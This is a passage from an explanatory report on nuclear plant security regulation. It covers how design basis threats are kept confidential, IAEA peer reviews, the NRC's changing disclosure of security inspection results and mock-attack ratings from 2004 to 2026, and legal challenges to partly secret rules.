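If the regulator publishes its list of measures, residents can learn quite a lot about a site's minimum defences, but very few people know the threat they are meant to counter. With a DBT, more people in the industry know the threat, but the important decisions are made in confidential security plans. The NRC's 2026 proposal would move the American system further toward the second approach.

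The IAEA wants states to protect the DBT itself as well as the intelligence behind it. In 2009 it explained that the DBT would be valuable to an attacker because engineers use it to design the defences. Anyone given the DBT would usually need official authorisation and a secure place to keep it. The IAEA's 2021 guide provides for regulators and operators to use the DBT and, where appropriate, for emergency services to receive the threat assessment. It makes no provision for legislators, residents or independent researchers.

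Officials should review the assessment regularly, and the IAEA gives every 12 to 18 months as an example. An attack anywhere in the world, a change in the law, a new type of facility or a request from an operator could also prompt a review, which need not lead to any changes. Between reviews, governments should have a way to warn operators about sudden threats, and the IAEA suggests preparing extra security measures in advance for each level of alert.

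### A published form with blank spaces

The 2021 guide ends with a model DBT, a form for governments to fill in. It has separate columns for armed and unarmed attackers, and a section for cyber attacks. The table compares some of the form's entries for armed attackers with the NRC's published outline of the sabotage threat.

| Characteristic | Entry in the IAEA's model | Published American outline |
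|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | A number | Withheld |
| Willingness to die | Yes or no | Yes |
| Weapons | Automatic, semi-automatic, side arms or knives | Automatic weapons, with exact types withheld |
| Explosives | Type and quantity | Vehicle bombs by land and water, with the size withheld |
| Grouping | Whether smaller groups can attack at once | One group or several |
| Inside help | Active or passive, violent or non-violent | Attackers may have it |

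For the items on the IAEA's form, the NRC publishes most of the qualitative answers and withholds the quantities. A reader could therefore check that the NRC had considered every item and still not know whether the defences would be adequate.

### The British division

The United Kingdom publishes a different part of its system, the principles that guide its inspectors' judgements. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates the civil nuclear industry, issued these *Security Assessment Principles* in 2017. The ten main principles cover subjects including leadership, staff competence, the supply chain, physical protection, cyber security, the trustworthiness of the workforce and policing. They describe the results a company should achieve. The company proposes how to achieve them in a security plan, which ONR must approve.

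A separate classified document describes the attackers. When ONR issued the principles, this was the *Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions*, which gave companies and inspectors the same account of the threat. The company has to show that its security arrangements would work against those attackers. The British public can therefore read how inspectors should judge a security plan, but cannot read the plan or the description of the attackers. The American public can read an outline of the attackers and, at least until the proposed changes take effect, a longer list of the physical measures that plants must have.

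The two countries also divide the guarding differently. American power plants employ private guards, but at the most sensitive British civil sites the armed guards are officers of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a specialist police force. The British government can therefore count on having armed police already on the site, whereas critics of the NRC worried about how long a police team would take to arrive. The same number of attackers in both DBTs would therefore not imply the same burden on the company or the same level of protection, though this doesn't prove that British sites are safer.

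### Learning from each other in private

Governments compare their security without publishing the details mainly through the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which sends teams of foreign experts to review a country's arrangements. The IAEA ran the first mission in 1996 and the hundredth in 2023, according to Lackner. The missions are voluntary. The 2005 amendment provides only that states "may" consult each other about their domestic systems, and the 2011 recommendations do not mention the missions, an omission that Lackner wants the IAEA to correct. Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant (2019) nonetheless observed in a policy brief on peer review that the service had become broadly accepted.

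A mission lasts about two weeks. The experts compare the country's laws and practices with IAEA guidance, talk to officials and visit facilities, according to IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, a collection of 100 good practices from the first 100 missions. The visits give foreign experts access that the host country's residents don't have.

The IAEA (2016) treats the team's report of its findings as "Highly Confidential", and public accounts give little idea of its contents. For example, a nine-person team reviewed the United States from February 26 to March 8, 2024. The IAEA (2024) announced that the team had looked at the relevant laws, the inspection system and the physical protection of a nuclear facility. The US Department of Energy (2024) reported that the IAEA's director general formally presented the final report to the deputy energy secretary in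 May. These accounts show that a review took place, but a country with security problems to hide could also arrange a review.

A host government can disclose more. Australia published the totals from its 2017 mission in the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *2017 IAEA IPPAS follow-up mission to Australia*: four recommendations, fifteen suggestions and five good practices. A legislator could use these figures to ask later whether the office has carried out all four recommendations. They are a poor basis for comparing countries, because one serious weakness could matter more than ten small ones, and teams may differ in how readily they write a formal recommendation.

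The experts also bring lessons back to their own countries. The Australian office reported that Australian specialists had taken part in eleven missions abroad in the previous five years. Since 2016 the IAEA has kept a database of good practices from the missions, and the database now has more than 500 entries. The IAEA adds an entry only with the host country's permission, and only officials designated by their governments can read the database.

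The database contains positive observations, which host governments can more easily agree to share. But an account of a defence that failed might teach other countries more than an account of one that worked. The IAEA protects vulnerable sites by keeping the full findings on weaknesses in confidential mission reports. The visiting experts may recognise the same weakness at home, but officials who were not on the mission will not learn about it unless the host tells them.

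The World Institute for Nuclear Security, a non-governmental organisation that opened in Vienna in 2008, runs workshops and training for security managers and publishes guides to good practice. Managers can discuss how to supervise guards, vet employees or explain security spending to a company's board without revealing the weaknesses of their own sites. The institute can't inspect a plant or order a company to change anything, so its influence depends on managers being willing to learn.

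### What outsiders can compare

The public can compare countries' formal commitments. A report on the Hiroshima for Peace website, for instance, lists which countries have signed and ratified nuclear security and safety agreements, and covers the IAEA's 2011 recommendations. Researchers can also read national laws where governments publish them, see whether private guards or police protect the plants, and count the missions a country has hosted. This information shows which governments have neglected the basic steps, but not how well the guards at any plant would perform.

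Fairly comparing the actual protection in both countries would require their DBTs, security plans and test results. GAO could compare the attackers assumed by the NRC and the Department of Energy because it had access to both agencies' secret documents. No equivalent auditor can do this across national borders. An IPPAS team comes closest, but it reviews one country at a time against IAEA guidance and reports to that country.

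Readers could not tell which countries had the best security even if every state published the number of attackers in its DBT. Under the treaty, states are meant to base their protection on the threats they face, so a country with little terrorism may reasonably prepare for a smaller group than one with an active insurgency. A reader would also need the threat assessment and the reasons for each adjustment to judge whether a low number reflects a low threat or a government saving money.

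## 2004 to 2026: security inspection results, withdrawn and partly restored

Until 2004, the NRC published security inspection results for each American nuclear plant and held back only material that specifically needed protection, such as Safeguards Information. Anyone could look up a plant's violations, the NRC's assessment of its performance and the dates of coming inspections, and roughly compare it with similar plants, according to the NRC's 2008 background paper *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information*.

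The results formed part of the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's programme for inspecting and grading power plants. Inspectors give each problem they find, called a "finding", a colour: green for very low significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. Plants also report performance figures, such as how reliably their intrusion alarms work, and the NRC colours these too. Most of the programme concerns reactor safety, and security is one of its seven parts.

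The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2008) attached copies of the 2002 ratings to its comments to the NRC. The copies show a white rating on a security indicator for the two reactors at the LaSalle plant and a yellow security finding, with a short description, for Vermont Yankee. People living near Vermont Yankee therefore knew that inspectors had found a substantial security problem there.

The NRC had twice considered whether such ratings would help an attacker, first while designing the programme in about 1999 and again after September 11, when it took its website offline and screened the contents before restoring them. Both times, according to UCS, it concluded that the ratings and short descriptions did not give attackers useful insight into a plant's weaknesses.

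### The withdrawal

In February 2004 NRC staff offered the commissioners six options, ranging from the system in use before September 11 to withholding all security information and removing security from the oversight programme. On March 29 the commissioners decided to keep security in the programme but publish none of the security results. The NRC announced the decision on August 4 and removed the information from its website. The NRC staff's *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2006) lists what became secret, including inspection schedules, findings and instructions for inspectors.

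The NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, said in the announcement (NRC, 2004) that the commissioners had deliberated for many months and were concerned that sensitive information "might be misused by those who wish us harm". He did not explain what had changed since the staff last judged the ratings harmless.

UCS suspected that the commissioners wanted to avoid bad publicity. The NRC had suspended force-on-force exercises after September 11 and was about to resume them at full scale in November 2004. Before the suspension, mock attackers had often destroyed a complete set of target equipment. But UCS had no direct evidence of this motive beyond the timing. The NRC was also tightening its general secrecy rules that year, which could explain the decision equally well.

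The NRC continued to send security inspection reports to the state where a plant stood and to any other state within the plant's ten-mile emergency planning zone. It also promised to keep local police and other federal agencies informed. Residents could request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the NRC expected to use the act's exemptions to refuse anything that could harm security.

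### A lower threshold for secrecy

That same year, the commissioners changed the general test for withholding information. In May 2002 they had approved a rule that staff should withhold information if publishing it would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". On May 7, 2004, they told staff to withhold information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to someone planning or carrying out an attack.

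The second test is easier to meet than the first because it requires only a possible, small benefit to the attacker, not a definite and substantial one. For example, it would be hard to show that the date of a plant's next security inspection gives a terrorist a clear and significant benefit, but an attacker might find it useful. Similarly, a white rating doesn't show anyone how to get into a plant, but it might help an attacker choose between two plants.

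Both tests are looser than the one for Safeguards Information, for which Congress also told the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions necessary. The ratings had been public because they were not Safeguards Information. After 2004 the NRC could withhold them as sensitive unclassified information, which is defined much less precisely.

Companies applied the looser standards inconsistently. In December 2007, after guards were found asleep at the Peach Bottom plant, the NRC publicly asked licensees five questions about whether their guards stayed alert. The power company Exelon published its whole response. Two other plants released only the covering letter, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, released nothing. UCS pointed out that either Exelon had disclosed sensitive information or the Tennessee Valley Authority had withheld harmless information.

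The secrecy also spread to reactor safety. According to Lochbaum (2015), in *NRC Restores Public Access to Information*, UCS learned in July 2014 that the NRC had for nearly a decade withheld every document it received from plant owners about fire protection and emergency planning. These subjects matter to people who might have to evacuate, whether or not anyone attacks the plant. UCS and four other organisations asked the NRC's chairman to reconsider, and the agency restored access.

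### Cover letters and reports to Congress

In August 2005 the commissioners asked the staff how the NRC could be more open about security, and in particular whether it could publish inspection reports once plants had permanently corrected the problems. Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director, replied in an NRC paper in February 2006, acknowledging that the restrictions had made it difficult to meet the agency's goal of openness. The restrictions also limited the public's involvement in decisions about security.

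The staff considered two kinds of public cover letter for security inspection reports. One would neither confirm nor deny that inspectors had found problems. The other would state whether there were findings, name the broad area they concerned, such as access control, and confirm that the plant had corrected the problem or temporarily compensated for it. The staff preferred the second. They accepted that someone could use the letters to follow a plant's record over time, but thought this information would be too crude to help an attacker. They also expected publicity to give licensees another reason to improve.

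If a plant had only a temporary fix for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, the NRC would hold back the letter until inspectors had verified a permanent repair, so the public would learn of the most dangerous problems last. Outsiders could not have taken a missing letter as a warning, because the inspection schedules were also secret and they would not have known when to expect one.

The staff also considered publishing the inspection reports with sensitive passages removed. They estimated that this would take about six additional full-time employees a year, compared with one for the detailed letters, and that the edited reports would have little value. Internal guidance from September 2005 advised against describing even corrected weaknesses, in case other plants shared them.

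In April 2006 the commissioners agreed to publish the cover letters for future inspections. The NRC (2006) announced that the letters would indicate whether inspectors had found any problems and whether the plant had corrected or compensated for them, without describing the problems. From 2007 the NRC also disclosed whether a finding involved a wider weakness, for example in how the plant identifies and solves problems. The letters still left out which area of security a finding concerned.

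Congress also required disclosure. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to report each year to one Senate committee and one House committee, in classified and unclassified versions, on the results of its mock attacks and the corrective action that followed. The NRC chose to cover its other security inspections as well, so the unclassified version became the main public account of security across the industry.

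In 2006 the NRC carried out 298 security inspections at power plants, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*. They produced 73 findings, 67 of very low significance and 6 of low to moderate significance. The report's public version did not name the plants. Results for the fuel facilities that handle weapons-usable material appeared only in the classified version.

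### The options paper of 2008

In July 2008 the NRC asked for public comment on what else it should disclose. It held four public meetings and contacted advocacy groups and NEI, the industry's trade group. That November, NRC staff summarised the responses and offered the commissioners three options in *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (2008).

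Members of the public complained that they learned about security at their local plant only from the news media or rumours. They mostly wanted to know how well a plant was performing overall and how it had done in mock attacks.

Advocacy groups wanted the NRC to release everything outside the formally protected categories. POGO's *Public Comment* (2008) accused the agency of "hiding behind 9/11 as an excuse not to inform the public". UCS accepted that the NRC had to withhold more than before September 11, but wanted the public to have its old rights to the rest. Before the attacks, the NRC had held public meetings on security almost monthly, and UCS's experts had regularly taken part. UCS also argued that secrecy protected badly run plants from financial pressure, because investors had been known to lower their forecasts for companies whose safety ratings worsened. The NRC's own staff had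 made a related argument in 2006, predicting that the letters would encourage better performance.

The industry, represented by NEI, thought the NRC was already very open and had struck a reasonable balance.

The staff proposed to release information about a plant's security performance only if it would not reveal a vulnerability, either at that plant or common to several plants, or help anyone plan or carry out an attack. The plant must also have already corrected the problem or adequately compensated for it, for instance by posting extra guards.

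The first condition is the most restrictive. If inspectors find a vehicle barrier too close to a reactor building, as they did at one plant in GAO's 2006 audit, and the licensee moves it, the problem at that plant is solved and the third condition is met. But describing the mistake could still reveal a vulnerability at other plants that had made the same one. Under these conditions, the NRC might publish that the plant had a physical protection finding, and the finding's colour, but not what went wrong.

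The staff's first option was to change nothing. Under the second, the annual report would name the plants with security findings and give each finding's area and colour, and the cover letters would include the same details. The NRC would also publish its method for rating findings and each plant's security indicator. Under the third, the NRC would again merge security completely with the safety ratings, as it had before September 11, and publish edited inspection reports and procedures. The staff thought this would be only slightly more open than the second option, because they would still have to remove the sensitive details. They recommended the second option and described the third as a longer-term goal.

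None of the options included UCS's most original suggestion, a temporary advisory panel cleared to read the restricted documents. Its members would include a state official, a reporter, a congressional staff member and representatives of the industry and a public interest group. The panel would compare the secret and public versions of the annual report, then publish its view on whether the NRC had good reasons for its omissions and whether the public version was fair. Under the other proposals, only people who worked for the agency could judge the editing, because outsiders would see only the edited report.

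The commissioners issued their decision on the paper on January 21, 2009, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2008*. The NRC's later practice combines parts of the second and third options. In 2012 the NRC announced that it would bring security back into its overall assessment of each plant from July 1, to give a fuller picture of a licensee's performance.

The restored ratings are less informative than those of 2002. The NRC's public summary now shows only whether a security finding is green or worse, so a white finding looks the same as a red one. A resident near a plant with a yellow finding, like Vermont Yankee's in 2002, would learn only that the problem was more than minor. The annual report published for 2025 does not name the plants with findings either, as the staff's second option had proposed.

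### What the report on 2025 shows

The latest edition of the NRC's annual *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 2025. The NRC carried out 162 security inspections that year, 156 at power plants and 6 at fuel facilities, and made 64 findings. Of these, 57 were green. Five were violations at the lowest of four severity levels, which form a separate scale that the NRC uses for fuel facilities and for certain violations at power plants, such as deliberate ones. The remaining two were more serious violations at power plants.

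The report also breaks the findings down by subject. Of the 61 findings at power plants, 41 came from computer security inspections, five from force-on-force inspections, three from access control inspections, and none from training inspections. Legislators and the public can see from these totals where the NRC found the most problems, but not what the problems were.

In 2025, the NRC held 33 mock attacks at 17 power plants and one fuel facility, and cancelled three others because of bad weather and a government shutdown. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy part of a complete set of vital equipment (in simulation) before the guards stop them. In an ineffective one, the licensee fails to show that it can carry out its protective strategy as its approved plan requires. The NRC gave no exercise its fourth rating, indeterminate,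 which is for exercises whose results it can't trust, for example because the referees made serious mistakes.

Both ineffective exercises led to green findings, meaning very low security significance. The NRC gave a green finding to every ineffective exercise between 2018 and 2025, even though an exercise is the closest thing to a real attack that it can observe. The 57 green findings were therefore not necessarily all about paperwork or faulty locks.

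The NRC puts further details of each finding, and of the mock attacks, in a separate document that it sends to the congressional committees but does not publish. For the 2024 report, the NRC's chairman told the Senate committee that there was nothing classified to report and instead sent the details in an unclassified enclosure that was still kept from the public, according to the NRC (2025).

### Comparing one year with another

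The power plant figures vary considerably from year to year. The table includes only power plant inspections because the public report for 2006 left out the fuel facilities.

| Year | Security inspections | Of which force-on-force | Findings | Findings above the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 298 | 21 | 73 | 6 |
| 2024 | 170 | 18 | 121 | 2 |
| 2025 | 156 | 17 | 61 | 2 |

The number of findings per ten inspections rose from about two in 2006 to seven in 2024, then fell to four in 2025. Security did not necessarily worsen or improve by the same proportions.

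One reason is that the NRC changed what it inspected. Its regular programme of cybersecurity inspections began in 2022 and has every year since produced more findings than any other kind of inspection. The NRC expects the number to fall as companies gain experience with the requirements. Excluding cybersecurity, there were only 20 findings at power plants in 2025.

The NRC also inspected less in 2025. In June it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items that each procedure required, unless a licensee was performing badly, and it paused routine security inspections during the shutdown from October 1 to November 12. The total number of inspections, including those at fuel facilities, fell by 10 percent from 2024, while findings fell by 48 percent. The smaller number of inspections cannot explain most of the drop in findings, but inspectors who check fewer items per visit also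 tend to find fewer problems. The NRC attributes the drop mainly to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and partly to its new approach to inspection. Outsiders cannot work out how much each contributed.

The meaning of a rating has also changed over time. In its report on 2006, the NRC said the significance of a finding from a mock attack depended on how far the attackers got and what equipment they reached. By 2025, it was treating an ineffective exercise as a green finding. A fall in the number of serious findings could therefore partly reflect the change in scale.

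Mock attacks are a better measure of whether guards can stop an attack, but there are too few of them to show a trend. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. If the underlying rate had stayed at one a year, chance would produce two or more in roughly one year out of four. The two failures in 2025, after none in 2024, are therefore weak evidence that security got worse. The published totals don't show whether the same plants failed repeatedly, which would be more worrying than eight failures at eight different plants.

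UCS raised a similar problem in 2008. The NRC had reported ten findings from 66 force-on-force inspections over three years, without breaking them down by year. UCS pointed out that a fall from six findings in the first year to one in the last would suggest improvement, while a rise from one to six would suggest decline. The NRC now publishes the number of ineffective exercises for each year, which answers that objection for mock attacks.

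### The 2026 changes to mock attacks

The NRC has since decided to stop rating its mock attacks in this way. The change is part of a wider effort to cut the cost of regulation under the 2024 ADVANCE Act and a presidential order of May 2025. In February 2026 the staff proposed reducing the eleven security inspection procedures to four. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) estimates that inspection time would fall from 287 hours a year at each site to between 149 and 170.

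The staff wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective" and no longer treat a failed exercise as a finding in itself. They argued that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and led to disputes over how the NRC planned the attacks. The simulations could also distort the results, since nobody fires real weapons and referees sometimes have to stop the action. Under the new approach, the licensee would use its own system for correcting problems to record any weaknesses, and NRC inspectors would review the corrections during routine inspections. NEI supported the change as a more constructive form of oversight.

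There is a reasonable case for this change, because a company that knows a failed exercise will count against it has a reason to argue for easier scenarios. The staff modelled the new system on emergency drills, in which plants already write their own scenarios and are expected to identify their own mistakes. But a plant has a reason to overlook a weakness that would be expensive to fix, and the formal finding had required it to take corrective action. The staff acknowledged that people might see the change as reducing licensees' accountability.

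Licensees may now also help write the mock attacks. The NRC chooses the equipment the attackers will try to destroy, the direction of the attack and the features of the DBT to include. The licensee can then write the detailed scenario, which the NRC must approve. The staff expected most or all plants to choose this option, and warned that scenario quality might vary.

The staff also told the commissioners about two changes that did not need their approval. The NRC would stop using mock attacks to test certain tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary, and would check these in other ways. It would also evaluate an industry-developed scoring system that limits how many features of the DBT the attackers could combine in one exercise. The scoring system is meant to keep scenarios within what a private guard force could reasonably defend against,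 the same consideration that shaped the DBT in 2003. If the NRC adopts it, a plant could do well in an exercise without facing everything in the DBT at once. The public could not judge how much easier the test was, because the DBT's details are secret.

The commissioners approved most of the plan in early April. They rejected a proposal to hold two NRC exercises in each inspection and kept the system that began in January, in which the NRC conducts one exercise at each plant every three years and observes another run by the licensee. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) goes further than the staff had proposed. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop conducting its own exercises and observe a single exercise run by the licensee. The staff must present a transition plan by June 2028, including how plants will manage without the mock attackers and simulation equipment that the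 NRC now provides.

In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman of UCS compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and argued that letting plant managers run the tests creates a conflict of interest that violates the law. The 2005 act requires the NRC to conduct the three-yearly evaluations and to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results, but it doesn't explicitly require the NRC to run the mock attacks itself. Whether observing plant-run tests satisfies the law will depend on how much control the NRC keeps over the scenarios, the attackers and the referees, which the transition plan has not yet settled.

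Lyman's criticism applies more to the period after 2028 than to the present, when the NRC still conducts one exercise and approves the scenario. The NRC's public explanation, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), emphasises the agency's power to approve the scenario but does not mention its plan to hand the exercises over to licensees.

### What will disappear from the public reports

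The new inspection procedures took effect on July 1, 2026. The staff had told the commissioners that the annual report to Congress would need a new format, because the NRC would no longer make formal judgements about the outcome of mock attacks. The yearly count of ineffective exercises, which goes back to 2018 in the latest report, cannot continue in its present form. The report on 2026 will also cover a year in which the NRC used two systems.

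Other changes will affect the remaining figures. The NRC will inspect each plant's cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. If inspectors find as many problems per inspection as in 2025, this change alone would cut cybersecurity findings from about 41 a year to 27, even if security did not improve. The NRC has also revised how it documents findings of very low significance, which could reduce the count further. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087* (2026), the staff no longer need the commissioners' approval to change the method for rating findings.

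The commissioners told the staff to adjust the NRC's oversight promptly if they see significant declines in licensees' performance. The staff can still look for such declines because they will have the exercise records and each plant's list of corrections. Residents and independent researchers have relied on the published outcomes, and the staff's February paper does not specify what will replace those outcomes.

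## 2005 to 2021: legal challenges to rules whose details are secret

By 2005 the NRC's public rule on the DBT had been out of date for two years, because the 2003 orders had replaced it with a version that outsiders could not read. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, which campaigns on nuclear safety in the area around California's Diablo Canyon plant, had sued the NRC over this. They argued that it had changed a rule without following the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires a federal agency to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to them. According to Public Citizen, the suit became moot when the NRC agreed to write a public rule. No court therefore decided whether the NRC could replace a public threat with a secret one by order.

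The suit affected how the NRC wrote the new rule. The NRC's *Proposed Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2005) includes the commissioners' votes on the draft. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan noted that the NRC was in litigation over whether the orders "amounted to improper rulemaking". He asked the staff not to present the rule as a simple codification of the orders, since the NRC had also learned from several years of applying them. He also wanted fewer mentions of the orders, because readers could not read them in full.

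In August 2005 the Energy Policy Act required the NRC to write a new rule. The act listed twelve factors, including attacks by several large, coordinated teams, large explosives, threats from the air and long-lasting fires. The NRC understood the act to mean that it had to consider each factor but did not have to adopt any of them. It published its draft on November 7, 2005, and took comments until late February 2006, a month longer than planned, because NEI, the industry's trade group, had asked for more time. The 919 comments came from about 903 individuals, thirteen citizen groups, one county, one utility and two industry groups. The NRC published the final rule on March 19, 2007.

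### Three ways to write a partly secret rule

In June 2005 the NRC's staff compared three ways of putting a secret threat into a legal rule.

The first option was to write all the details into the rule and withhold the rule from the public, who would have had no notice of it and no chance to comment. The staff rejected this because the NRC would have had to invent a new procedure, which might have violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

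The second option was to remove every detail from the public rule and refer to a restricted document instead. That would have given attackers the least information, but the staff doubted that people could comment meaningfully on a rule without details.

The staff chose the third option. The public rule would describe the attackers in about as much detail as before, and the specifics would go in the restricted adversary characteristics documents, which the rule would not formally refer to. The staff reasoned that attackers would probably assume the published details anyway.

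When the NRC published the draft, it presented this as a compromise between denying attackers useful details and respecting the public's "vital stake" in the plants' security.

### What the text fixes and what it leaves open

The 2007 text is more specific about tactics than the previous sabotage rule, which did not require plants to prepare for more than one group of attackers. Under the new rule, plants must prepare for one or more groups, groups combined with individuals, and individuals acting separately.

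Public comments helped clarify the draft's description of attackers operating "as one or more teams". Commenters pointed out that a licensing board had found similar wording ambiguous in 2005, in a case about the Catawba plant. A company might read "or" as a choice and prepare for only one possibility. The NRC did not accept that the phrase was necessarily ambiguous, but rewrote it so that a plant must be able to defend against each type of attack.

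In other places the NRC made the text less specific. The old rule described weapons "up to and including" a certain kind, while the new one lists them after "including", which sets no upper limit. The NRC also removed the words that limited vehicles to four-wheel drive and inside help to one individual. These changes let the NRC assume a stronger attacker without amending the rule, but the limits of the assumed threat now appear only in restricted documents.

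The NRC explained how it chose the number of attackers without disclosing the number. It analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, including a few unusually large ones, and studied attacks on protected sites and terrorists' training manuals. It also considered whether September 11 was one attack by nineteen people. The government's annual terrorism report described it as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation counted it as one act by four teams. Because the number is secret, readers can assess the method but not whether the NRC used it to choose a sensible number.

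The theft DBT shows that one kind of site can have to meet a stricter standard than another without the published requirements showing it. In 2007 the NRC stated that the published legal requirements for theft and sabotage were the same, that the restricted documents differed on how companies should comply, and that the differences were classified. A year earlier, GAO had found that the NRC's staff wanted some weapons in the theft DBT that they left out of the sabotage DBT.

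### The charge of secret lawmaking

Several commenters accused the NRC of turning its secret orders into a rule in a way that avoided public scrutiny. They argued that because the published text left out the specifics, the NRC could change what plants had to do without telling the public, which amounted to secret rulemaking.

They also objected to who had seen the restricted drafts. Before the original comment period ended, the NRC had shown them to licensees at NEI's request, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. The public could not read the drafts or learn what principles the NRC and the industry had discussed. Some commenters suspected that the rule rested on private communications with the industry, and asked the NRC to publish at least the general and legal points without the protected details.

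The industry had a similar complaint about the NRC's freedom to change the details. Its commenters wanted the restricted documents incorporated into the rule, so the NRC would have to consult before revising them. They feared the NRC could impose expensive new measures by changing what it called guidance. The NRC refused, partly because incorporating the documents might have made them subject to disclosure.

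The NRC told all these critics that the published rule contained every legal requirement for licensees. It said the adversary characteristics documents and related regulatory guides only described ways to comply and were not legally enforceable, so they did not need public comment. It also argued that people could understand the rule without seeing these documents, and had already commented on the number of attackers, the amount of explosive and the types of weapon.

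On access, the NRC replied that NEI and the two states had the necessary clearance and a need to know, in NEI's case because it helped licensees plan their defences. The NRC had not shared the drafts to obtain comments on the rule, and had neither received nor considered any non-public comments. Even so, NEI, unlike a citizen group, could write its public comments knowing what the rule's general wording meant in practice.

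In a letter to the NRC's chairman, POGO commented on the drafts without having access to them. It claimed that plants had needed to prepare for only three attackers before September 11 and that the NRC had raised the number to just five. On the advice of military sources, POGO had earlier argued for at least twelve to fourteen, the size of an American special forces squad. It also criticised the NRC's commissioners for pressing the Department of Energy to classify a film about weapons that terrorists use.

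The NRC could not confirm or deny such figures. When the Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned for a stronger DBT, the NRC declined to compare the group's requests with the existing requirements because the comparison could reveal the limits of the threat. The public could therefore argue for a number but could not find out whether the NRC had already adopted it, or why it had chosen a lower one.

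### How far the NRC's reply holds

The NRC's distinction between rules and guidance is common in American law. Agencies often publish a general requirement and then describe one acceptable way to meet it, leaving companies free to propose another. This works well for a vehicle barrier, since a company could use concrete blocks, steel posts or a ditch and show that its choice stops the vehicle.

This reasoning works less well for the number of attackers, because a number is not a method of compliance. The published text requires a plant to defeat "multiple groups" without giving their size, and four attackers in two pairs would fit those words. If the restricted documents assume a larger force, a plant that prepared for only four would be following the published text, which the NRC called complete, but the NRC seems unlikely to approve its security plan.

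The mock attacks would also expose the difference, because the NRC designs them around the DBT, including the restricted details. Until this year, the NRC could turn a failed exercise into a formal finding. The guards whom GAO watched leave their posts too early clearly treated the secret number as the one they had to meet. A company may therefore have little practical choice but to follow the guidance, even if it has no legal duty to do so.

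The NRC's documents were also inconsistent about this. In its June 2005 analysis, the staff wrote that the adversary characteristics documents would include "requirements" consistent with those in the 2003 orders. By 2007 the NRC held that the adversary characteristics documents contained no binding requirements.

The distinction also matters for cost. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate for public safety, only when it requires more than that. The NRC had treated its 1994 vehicle bomb rule as going beyond adequate protection, so it weighed the rule's costs and benefits. In 2007 it treated the whole DBT as part of adequate protection and denied that cost had influenced the published rule. But it added that cost might play a part in decisions about how to comply, as described in the restricted documents.

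If those decisions include the list of weapons, the NRC can consider cost when choosing the weapons only by treating the list as something other than a requirement. The staff had dropped several weapons after NEI objected to the cost, but the staff gave other reasons. Outsiders cannot tell whether cost affected the final list, because the list and most of the reasoning are restricted.

The NRC accepted one limit on its freedom, agreeing that it should carry out a documented evaluation whenever a changed threat led it to revise the restricted documents. An auditor such as GAO can later examine the evaluation, but the public does not learn from it that the standard has changed.

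### The guidance revision of 2022

On March 3, 2022, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that it had revised its restricted guide to the sabotage design-basis threat for the first time since 2007. According to the two-page public notice, *Guidance for the Application of Radiological Sabotage Design-Basis Threat* (2022), the revision changed the adversary characteristics to match changes in the NRC's security requirements since then. It also clarified points that had come up in inspections, mock attacks and enforcement cases. Because the guide is Safeguards Information, the notice did not disclose the specific changes or whether the assumed attacker had become stronger or weaker.

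The NRC had sent a draft to cleared stakeholders with a need to know on December 23, 2015, and given them until March 7, 2016 to comment. The commissioners approved the final edits in a non-public memorandum in November 2021. The comments, the NRC's replies to them and the commissioners' instructions are all restricted.

The NRC's handling of the 2022 revision weakens its 2007 defence of the process. It emphasised then that every comment it considered was public and that it had not shared the restricted drafts to obtain comments. This time it did share the draft to obtain comments, and every comment it received is secret. The NRC deliberately did not announce the draft, so residents did not learn that a revision was under way through a public invitation to comment.

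The notice repeats that licensees do not have to follow the guide. It also calls the guide a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress reject agency rules. That act defines a rule broadly enough to include guidance, so the label does not prove that the guide is binding.

There is better evidence in the notice's list of the plants it covers, which refers to an NRC order of March 20, 2006, titled *Order Requiring Compliance with Updated Adversary Characteristic*. The NRC issued that order a month after public comments on the DBT rule closed and a year before it finished the rule. Unlike guidance, an order legally binds the licensee that receives it. At least some of the threat specifics therefore seem to have been compulsory through orders, even if the NRC was right that the guides were not.

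The critics were largely right that the NRC could change important details without public notice, although it announced in 2022 that it had made one such change. Their claim that this was unlawful was weaker, because Congress had required the NRC to protect security details and the law allows agencies to write guidance without public comment. No court ruled on the question.

### Aircraft and the Ninth Circuit

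After the 2007 rule, Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the state of New York asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn the NRC's decision to leave air attacks out of the DBT. California supported them. They could challenge this exclusion because the NRC had made it public and given reasons for it. They could not have argued in the same way that the number of attackers was too low, because they did not officially know the number.

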